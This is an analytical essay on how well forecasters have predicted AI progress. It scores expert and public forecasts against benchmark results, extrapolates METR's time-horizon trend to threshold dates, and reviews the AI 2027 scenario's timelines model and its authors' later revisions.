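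The table shows how this forecaster would score with the honest answer and with three others: an overconfident one (5%, 60%, 20%, 10% and 5%), a vague one (20% for every period) and the single date 2028. The last row gives the average of each column, weighted by the forecaster's real beliefs.

| Milestone arrives | Honest | Overconfident | Vague | "2028" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.025 | 1.315 | 0.800 | 2.000 |
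| 2028 | 0.625 | 0.215 | 0.800 | 0.000 |
| 2029 | 0.725 | 1.015 | 0.800 | 2.000 |
| 2030 | 0.825 | 1.215 | 0.800 | 2.000 |
| Later or never | 0.925 | 1.315 | 0.800 | 2.000 |
| Expected score | 0.775 | 0.890 | 0.800 | 1.400 |

The single date gets a perfect score in 2028 and the worst possible score otherwise, which the forecaster expects to happen 70% of the time. The honest answer has the best expected score, and this is true in general. If p stands for the probabilities someone believes and r for the ones they report,

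expected score = 1 − Σp² + Σ(r − p)²

The last term is zero only when r equals p, so either overstating or understating confidence worsens the score. This is why LEAP pays prizes for accuracy under scoring rules.

The Brier score gives no credit for near misses. A forecast that puts all its probability on 2028 scores 2, the worst possible score, whether the milestone arrives in 2029 or never. A ranked version of the score squares the errors in the cumulative probabilities instead, so a forecast that is one year off gets a smaller penalty than one that is three years off.

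A single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. A scorer needs about 240 independent questions to tell a forecaster whose "70%" events happen 70% of the time from one whose "70%" events happen 60% of the time, with less than a 5% chance of error either way. Forecasting sites have records of that length on other subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions, in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were biased in some important areas. AI forecasters have far fewer settled questions.

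### What the panel expected and what happened

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 1,400 members of the public. The table compares median forecasts with results. A dash means there is no figure.

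| Measure | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Todd | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | similar to experts | 27% | – | 41% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | – | – | – | 32% | 94% by September |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | similar to experts | 50% | 97% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | 14% | – | – | 23% | 33% or 53% by about the end of 2025 |
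| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | – | $90 billion | – | – | $100 billion by July |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, end of 2025 | 4% | similar to experts | – | – | 5.7% |

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. AI passed the median expert's forecast for 2030 more than four years early. Todd's forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 appears even less accurate, at 62 points too low, but it may be labelled with the wrong year. The expert panel's questionnaire asked about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, and the median forecast for 2025 was almost exactly 32%. If Todd's figure was also for 2025, it was 9 points too low. According to Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, OpenAI funded its development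 and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

LiveCodeBench Pro tests AI on problems from programming contests. When it came out in June 2025, the leading models solved none of the hard ones, according to PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims*. In November and December 2025, LEAP's experts gave a median forecast of 33% on the hard problems by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025. A reader's comment on the institute's report attributes such large changes in score to the small number of hard problems. There were only 15, so 33% is five correct answers. Earlier models had solved three between them, and GPT-5.2 added two.

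The 80% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes 80% of the time. It was 1.5 hours when LEAP asked about it on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Most of the progress that panelists expected by December had happened within three weeks. Todd's forecast of 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, still looked on track in October.

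Forecasters had underestimated revenue before. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey in which 421 people predicted the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, when it grew nearly fivefold. Even from the correct starting figure, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

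An outdated starting figure matters more for workplace use. LEAP told its panelists that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours in September 2024, so a forecast of 4% meant a doubling. Economists have since revised the data, and Murphy and colleagues now put the share at about 4.1% in November 2024. Growth from 4.1% to 5.7% is an increase of about 40%. The panel's forecast was therefore too low, even though it assumed faster growth than occurred.

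LEAP's experts and superforecasters barely differ in their forecasts, while the public's forecasts were lower on most questions. This supports only part of Todd's claim that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and that experts did better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions settled by mid-2025 in an earlier tournament, held in 2022 with 169 participants. Knowledge of AI and skill at forecasting seem to have helped about equally.

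A LEAP survey published in February 2026 asked superforecasters when AI would beat them on a forecasting benchmark. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment objects to calling their answers "bullish". De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters on that benchmark by July 2026.

### Todd's two mistakes

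In early 2025, Todd could see that AI had been improving faster since 2024, but he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. He often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued.

Suppose an ability doubled every twelve months on the old trend and every four months on the new one. Over two years, the old trend multiplies it by 4 and the new one by 64. A forecaster who thinks these are the only two possibilities might choose the midpoint in doublings, which is 16. That is four times too low if the fast trend continues and four times too high if the slow one returns. The forecaster's uncertainty is reasonable, but a distribution with one peak near 4 and another near 64 would express it better.

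Todd's other mistake was to measure progress in percentage points. If a benchmark score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, a forecaster who expects two more points every six months predicts 12% after another two years. If the score instead keeps doubling every six months, it reaches 64% in that time. In Todd's comparison, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, and much bigger than going from 10% to 12%.

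A percentage score can't keep doubling past 100%, so it helps to track the odds, which are the number of right answers for each wrong one. At low scores, the odds and the score are nearly equal. At a score of 50% the odds are 1, and each doubling of the odds raises the score, first to 67%, then 80%, then 89%. The best FrontierMath score rose from 1% in June 2024 to 29% in August 2025, so the odds doubled about every 2.6 months. They then doubled about every 2.5 months as the score rose to 94% in September 2026.

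Someone who relied on the trend in August 2025 would have predicted about 54% for the end of that year, but the result was 41%, even though the trend looks very steady in hindsight. The same method gives about 96% for the end of 2026.

### How many results fell inside the ranges

On many questions, LEAP panelists give a 25th and a 75th percentile as well as a median. If they are well calibrated, about half of the results should fall between the 25th and 75th percentiles. For each percentile, the table uses the median of the experts' answers.

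| Question | 25th to 75th percentile | Result | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 23% to 41% | 41% | yes, just |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 38% to 70% | 94% by September 2026 | no, above |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 52% to 93% | 94% by September 2026 | no, above |
| Work hours assisted, end of 2025 | 2.5% to 6% | 5.7% | yes |

Good calibration would put two of the four results inside the ranges, as happened here, but all four were above the median forecast. The ranges were wide enough, at least for 2025, but too low. Todd counts three results inside his own ranges and two outside, and both misses forecast much slower progress than occurred. Two of his three successes, on time horizons and revenue, were forecasts for the end of 2026, which had not arrived when he counted.

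These counts probably exaggerate how much forecasters underestimated AI progress. If AI passes a 2030 forecast in 2026, the forecast already counts as a miss, but a forecast that is too optimistic can't be counted as a miss until 2030. The forecasts for the end of 2025 avoid this problem, and the experts' errors on them were fairly small. Three of the four rows also concern the same benchmark, so they are nearly the same surprise counted three times.

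The 421 respondents in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed forecast benchmark scores more accurately. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also nearly exact on a test of machine-learning research. Their forecasts were 20 points too low on cybersecurity, about 13 points too low on computer use, and 7 points too high on software engineering. Most of them were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

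Their success on FrontierMath owed a lot to timing. In December 2024, midway through the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that this was already higher than earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. Respondents who answered after the announcement gave higher forecasts. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later, so a government can't use accuracy about next year's benchmarks to decide whose timeline to believe.

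Those respondents did worse when asked for the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and 65% for the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.515, slightly worse than the 0.5 from answering 50% every time, but three questions are far too few to judge the respondents.

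A question's wording can also distort a score. The median LEAP expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, much higher than the surveyed AI researchers' median forecast of 2054 implied. Many experts who gave low forecasts pointed out that at least two years must pass between publishing a solution and receiving the prize, so some of those forecasts may reflect the waiting period more than doubt about AI.

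### Schrittwieser's comparison with early 2020

In September 2025, before LEAP's first results were public, Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, published an essay called "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again". He compared the debate about AI with the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when politicians and journalists kept treating a global pandemic as a remote possibility long after the growth in cases had made it predictable. He argued that commentators on AI were making the same mistake when they saw models fail at a task and concluded that AI would never do it well, even though AI attempting it at all had been science fiction a few years earlier.

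Schrittwieser expected models to work on their own for an eight-hour day by mid-2026, and at least one model to match human experts across many industries by the end of that year. He based these forecasts on METR's time horizons and on an OpenAI test of work from 44 occupations, in which the best models were approaching the quality of experienced professionals.

Later breakthroughs in mathematics support him. Todd recalls that the AI critic Gary Marcus had called Eric Schmidt's forecast of such breakthroughs "pure fantasy". The laboratory evidence also shows that people underestimate exponential growth even when they know it will continue.

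The comparison with coronavirus is weaker where the quantity that is growing isn't what people care about. Every extra coronavirus case was a sick person, but a higher benchmark score may not change anyone's work. Many of those who spoke of an AI bubble in 2025 were doubting profits and productivity, and rising scores don't refute those doubts. The early exponential growth in coronavirus cases also lasted only weeks, so extrapolating it soon became a mistake too.

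Schrittwieser gave dates without probabilities, so his forecasts can only be scored as right or wrong, and the result depends on the level of reliability required. At 80% reliability, the longest time horizon in May 2026 was about three hours, well short of a working day. But he was extending METR's trend for 50% reliability, at which time horizons are much longer.

In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, Kucharski suggests a remedy that works for both sides, which is to write down what they expect and compare it with what happens, because people who fail to imagine exponential growth also tend to forget that they failed. He wonders how much better the debate about COVID would have been if policymakers and commentators had done this routinely.

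### Where forecasters expected too much

Todd finds that company leaders were the main group to expect AI progress too early, though only slightly. Someone who assumed that anything leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have forecast well. In 2025 leaders predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. If those waits also stretch by a factor of one to three, it would arrive between 2026 and 2037, but a rule drawn from six-month promises may not hold over several years. AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress, was also a little early. Events moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described.

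AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) scores predictions more strictly, and AI company leaders do worse on it. By September 2026 it had graded five prominent predictions and counted one as correct, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Those it counted as wrong include predictions by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would write 90% of code, by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human, and by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce, all by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are unlikely to be the most careful ones. It also gives a prediction that comes true six months late the same grade as one that never comes true.

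Todd and most other forecasters predicted that AI would have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and none had appeared by October 2026. The share of US workers who had used generative AI for work in the past week grew from about three in ten in late 2024 to nearly four in ten in mid-2026, but Poleg notes that the share of working hours it assists was rising slowly. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that in 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use generative AI, though in most of these occupations fewer than half do.

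Faster progress in AI doesn't settle the argument about its effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Outside benchmarks, forecasters have sometimes expected too much. Respondents in Epoch AI's review predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. An Open Philanthropy analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament found that participants underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

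Benchmark trends can slow too. The respondents who predicted 88% on the software-engineering test had seen the score jump from 55% to 72% with o3, and some argued that scores usually rise quickly to the maximum once they start climbing steeply. The score ended 2025 at 81%. Epoch AI doubts that faulty questions explain the shortfall, because different models had together solved 87% of the problems. A percentage score is of little use for forecasting once AI nears the maximum, and by September 2026 FrontierMath had only six points left to gain. METR's time horizon has no maximum, so forecasters can extend its trend much further ahead.

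## From METR's time-horizon trend to a range of dates

To get a date from METR's trend, a forecaster has to pick a task length that would matter, such as a month of skilled work, and estimate how quickly AI is approaching it. The calculation is simple, but small changes to its inputs move the answer from 2027 to 2036. Many people see only the chart, not this calculation. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the chart "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter a great deal.

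### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that take a person from about a second to 30 hours. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of them, and set each task's length at the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) For 21 tasks nobody had timed, METR used researchers' estimates.

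AI agents then attempted every task about eight times. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. If β is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h. The 80% horizons Kwa and colleagues found were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

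The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeds at a third, always fails at a third and has mixed results on the rest.

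### Three versions of the trend

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3 reached 110 minutes in 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons over that period gives a doubling time of about seven months, which METR has since revised.

| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 paper, as revised | 170 | 207 days (6.8 months) for models since 2019 |
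| January 2026 update | 228 | 196 days (6.5 months) since 2019, 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023 |
| November 2026 report | longer and more open-ended tasks added | about 3.6 months |

Some of this acceleration may come from the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January update, increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, but the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth from the 165 days measured on the old tasks.

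Separate evidence suggests that progress sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) used the original task suite and estimated that the doubling time fell from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 days in 2025.

By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the January suite, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) therefore used new, harder tasks. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks that have checkable answers. The 110-minute horizon for o3 and the 27-hour horizon come from different tests, so a line drawn between them is only approximate.

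### The threshold formula

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

time to threshold = doubling time × log2(threshold/present horizon)

The number of doublings still needed is the base-2 logarithm of the target horizon divided by the present one. A working month of 167 hours is 6.2 times the present 27 hours, so it is 2.6 doublings away. A working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings away, and ten working years are 9.5 doublings away. The table gives the wait in months from November 2026.

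| Doubling time | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) | Ten working years (20,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 9 | 22 | 34 |
| 4.3 months | 11 | 27 | 41 |
| 7 months | 18 | 43 | 67 |
| 12 months | 32 | 75 | 114 |

The first three rows use rates that METR has measured. The last uses an invented slowdown, but *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, gives a reason to expect one. It attributes the recent speed to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Once that training takes up a sizable share of their computing budgets, it can't keep growing faster than the budgets do. The commentary expected horizons to return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It estimated the fast pace at a factor of ten a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. METR's figure for November was the same,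 so the slowdown had not begun by then.

Choosing a threshold matters about as much as choosing a rate. Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because new employees become useful after about that long. But someone who wants AI to do a month's work reliably might prefer the 80% horizon. If that horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% one, using it adds two to two and a half doublings, or seven to nine months at the current rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that the same change adds at least 14 months at the older rate.

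If all twelve combinations in the table are equally likely, half of the dates fall within 32 months, by July 2029. The 80% interval runs from October 2027 to February 2033, and the mean is in spring 2030. The six earliest dates span 22 months, while the six latest span 80. The distribution is right-skewed because the formula multiplies its inputs, so a slow rate combined with a high threshold gives a very late date.

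### How the first extrapolation has held up

Kwa and colleagues published a range of their own. They perturbed their data 10,000 times, varying the tasks, the models and the human times, and recalculated the date of a one-month horizon each time. The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. (Elsewhere in the paper the range ends in mid-2031.)

At the rate METR now measures, AI will reach a one-month horizon around September 2027, before that interval begins. Kwa and colleagues warned that the interval left out future changes in the trend and the question of whether the tasks resemble real work, which together made up most of their uncertainty. Von Foerster's margin of error also left out future changes in the trend, though he did not say so. Kwa and colleagues also tried using only models from 2024 and 2025, which moved about half of the probability to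 2027 or earlier. They had little confidence in that version because it used only seven models, but so far it looks like the better forecast.

Later extrapolations have the same problem. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the trend to time horizons of a working month and a working year, also with 10,000 resamples. It states that its bands reflect variation between the selected models but not uncertainty in METR's task sample.

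### Doublings that get shorter

So far every doubling has taken the same time. If each takes a fixed fraction s of the time of the one before, n doublings take

D × (1 − s^n)/(1 − s)

where D is the length of the first. With D at 3.6 months and s at 0.9, so that each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, AI reaches a working year in about 17 months instead of 22. The whole infinite series adds up to D/(1 − s), here 3.6/0.1 or 36 months, when the horizon becomes infinite.

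| Each doubling compared with the last | Working month | Working year | Ten working years | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 10 months | 29 months | 53 months | never |
| The same | 9 | 22 | 34 | never |
| 5% shorter | 9 | 20 | 28 | 72 months |
| 10% shorter | 9 | 17 | 23 | 36 months |
| 20% shorter | 8 | 13 | 16 | 18 months |

Measurements over the next year will do little to show which row is right. When steady doubling gives a horizon of 167 hours, the 10% curve gives about 200, and METR's error bars are far wider than that difference.

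Past data help a little more. From early 2019 to November 2026, the horizon grew from two seconds to 27 hours, or nearly 16 doublings in about 93 months. If we work backwards from the present rate, that growth would have taken only 56 months with steady doubling, 150 on the curve with 10% shortening, and 88 on the 5% curve. The 5% curve therefore comes close, but so does a horizon that doubled every seven months until the start of 2024 and every four and a half months after that. The 5% curve leads to an infinite horizon in late 2032, while the history with two fixed doubling times never leads to one.

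An infinite horizon is less absurd than an infinite population, because it means only that the AI's success rate stays above 50% however long the task is. People who can manage a one-year project can often manage a two-year one, and an AI with similar persistence might jump from month-long tasks to tasks of any length. Kwa and colleagues allow that artificial general intelligence could technically have an infinite horizon. If it does, growth must be superexponential for some period before then, because an exponential trend never reaches infinity in finite time. This is a reason to expect doubling times to shorten eventually, but it doesn't show when they will start shortening or how quickly.

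### The dispute over AI 2027's curve

The AI 2027 scenario came with a timelines model that forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. One of the model's two methods extends METR's time-horizon trend to a threshold. The model puts a lot of weight on the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last.

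In June 2025 the blogger titotal criticized both methods at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply that agrees with much of the critique, highlights the central objection that the model gives about 40% probability to a curve that reaches infinity within a few years from any starting point. The formula above has the same property, since the time to infinity, D/(1 − s), doesn't depend on the present horizon. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each doubling after that takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon reaches infinity in 36 months, whether AI can now do 27-hour tasks or 27-second ones.

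AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* credits titotal with finding a few mistakes, but rejects most of the criticisms and denies that the mistakes add up to a bad model. In earlier comments, the forecasters granted that their curve was crude. They would have given steep acceleration a much lower chance if they had started from a shorter horizon, so in effect they had tuned the curve to the horizon at the time.

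That reply deals with the 27-second case. It also means the forecasters based the curve's shape on their judgment about AI at around today's level, and the long record behind METR's chart did little to test it. When METR compared curves for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. A forecaster who expects the trend to change can't be expected to match it closely. But the forecast put 40% of its probability on a curve that reaches infinity, so readers needed to know how much of the early date came from the data and how much from the choice of curve.

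In August 2025, a commenter replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, while AI 2027's published curve reached four hours by the end of that year. The highest public 80% horizon was still about three hours in May 2026. The forecasters had meanwhile found a bug in how their simulation handled AI speeding up research. According to their comment in *tdko's Shortform*, the corrected curve fit past data much better but fit GPT-5 slightly worse.

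More recent evidence favours somewhat shorter timelines. METR (2026) estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if such acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. AI 2027's forecasters have also moved their dates earlier. However, outsiders can't check METR's estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found informative. METR's doubling time for public models has shortened much less, from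 4.3 months to 3.6.

### Error bars at long horizons

The formula also depends on the present horizon, which METR measures less precisely as it grows, because long tasks are scarce and METR has more often had to guess how long they take. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, so the uncertainty about the present horizon amounts to 13 months of progress at the current rate.

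The doubling time in METR's trend is more certain than the horizons themselves. If METR's tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon is too long by a similar factor, and the slope of the trend barely changes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by allowing for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about four months of progress on the trend. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. It remains untested whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, those tasks look shorter than they should, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

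Nobody knows whether each doubling is an equal step for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's 228 tasks, finds that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no available measure of AI ability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale. Extending a straight line from 27 hours to 2,000 assumes that the doublings ahead are about as hard as the ones already measured. Tasks that long could be harder or easier than this assumes, so the table above has rows for both.

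### Checkable tasks and real work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring. The people METR timed were also new to each project, as a freelancer would be. When Kwa and colleagues tried some of METR's own software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the AI's results matched what the contractors' times predicted. Measuring a working year by an experienced employee's output therefore moves the date 8 to 15 months later at the current rate.

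AI also does worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with no clear feedback or with conditions that change along the way. How much this delays automation depends on whether the gap is growing. If AI's horizon on messy work is always a tenth of its horizon on clean work, the delay is a fixed 3.3 doublings, or 12 months at the current rate. If the messy horizon doubles more slowly, the delay grows with every doubling. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for messiness and found that AI improved at similar rates on the messier and cleaner halves, although even the messier tasks were fairly clean.

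Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is large and growing. Naam compares figures from inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons estimated for the same models, at 80% reliability. The estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. However, the METR-style estimates are converted from an index of benchmark scores, and four months is a short time to measure growth. Critics also object that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible.

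Other tests of real work support the same conclusion about AI's current level of ability, though not necessarily about the trend. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. METR's November tests included designing new AI evaluations. Its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

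Any finite horizon on METR's tasks therefore probably falls short of full automation. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than its predecessors at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. A forecaster can calculate when AI will reach a 2,000-hour horizon and still not know whether companies will then need people to choose projects and judge results. Even an infinite horizon might not settle that question if all the tasks used to measure it have checkable answers.

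## The AI 2027 scenario and its authors' later forecasts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story by five forecasters about how AI might take over AI research from people. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain from the unreliable AI assistants of mid-2025 to superintelligence at the end of 2027. In the nineteen months after publication, two of the forecasters moved their forecasts later by years and then earlier again.

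In the story, the AI agents of 2025 can order a burrito but often get it wrong, while less visible coding agents change how programmers work. OpenBrain builds the largest data centres in the world, and in January 2027 it has a model that never stops learning. During 2027, AI advances from doing all of the coding to superintelligence. The authors first wrote a "race" ending, then added a "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome.

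AI 2027 states that its goal is "predictive accuracy". The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and it includes many figures that others can check later.

### A most likely year with later medians

When the scenario came out, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive, but their median forecasts were later. The median was 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and 2031 for Eli Lifland, who leads the all-time rankings of RAND's forecasting programme. By AGI they mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which they now call a "top-expert-dominating AI".

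Right-skewed uncertainty is enough to explain a median later than the mode. A scenario can be earlier than the mode if it is written step by step, as Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote theirs, one period after another until they reached an ending. Suppose a story has four steps left, each independently having a 40% chance of taking 3 months, 30% of taking 6, 20% of taking 12 and 10% of taking 24. Three months is the most likely length of every step, so a writer who always picks the most likely development finishes the story in a year. The chance of finishing that soon is 0.4^4, or 2.6%. The most likely total is two years, and the median is two and a half.

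Many readers took 2027 as a firm prediction. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario saying they didn't know when AGI would arrive. Two months later, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* listed errors in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror. Inc's headline, for example, was about an expert who "Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027".

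Several of the articles also compared the old mode with a new median, which made the revision look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Measured from the middle of 2027, the old mode, the delay appears to be three and a half years. One reader, commenting on a new model from the AI Futures Project, described "a 4 year delay from 2027 to 2031" and lost some trust in the forecasters because of it.

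The authors accept part of the blame, because they hadn't reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They had also put the year in the title.

### Later dates in 2025, earlier dates in 2026

The table shows both authors' medians. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A dash means there is no figure.

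| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo, automated coder | Lifland, automated coder | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | – | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | – | – | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | – | – |

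Lifland gave two reasons for the later dates in July 2025. One was corrections to the scenario's timelines model, which titotal had criticized the month before. The other was "downlift", presumably a reference to METR's finding that AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower in early 2025. Kokotajlo said in November that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. The project then replaced its old model with the AI Futures Model, which put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one.

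METR's finding did not hold for long. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that some of the same programmers were now 18% faster with AI (with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower) and that new recruits were 4% faster. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because programmers who expected AI to help them a lot were less likely to take part.

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's figures with events and estimated that progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, takeoff begins 21 months after the scenario's publication and ends after 33. At 65% of that pace, it would begin after 32 months and end after 51, so it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved these dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff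 to grow more slowly in future. They later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, which would put the takeoff between August 2027 and December 2028 without the adjustment for slower growth.

The 65% depends on how they average. Taking the median over individual predictions instead of over categories gives 84%, which would start the takeoff about seven months earlier. The predictions also fared very differently:

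| Measure | Scenario | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |

AI's contribution to research was further behind. The authors' estimate for the end of 2025 was similar to their original assumption for the start of the scenario, mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of the starting level. This measure surprised them nine months later.

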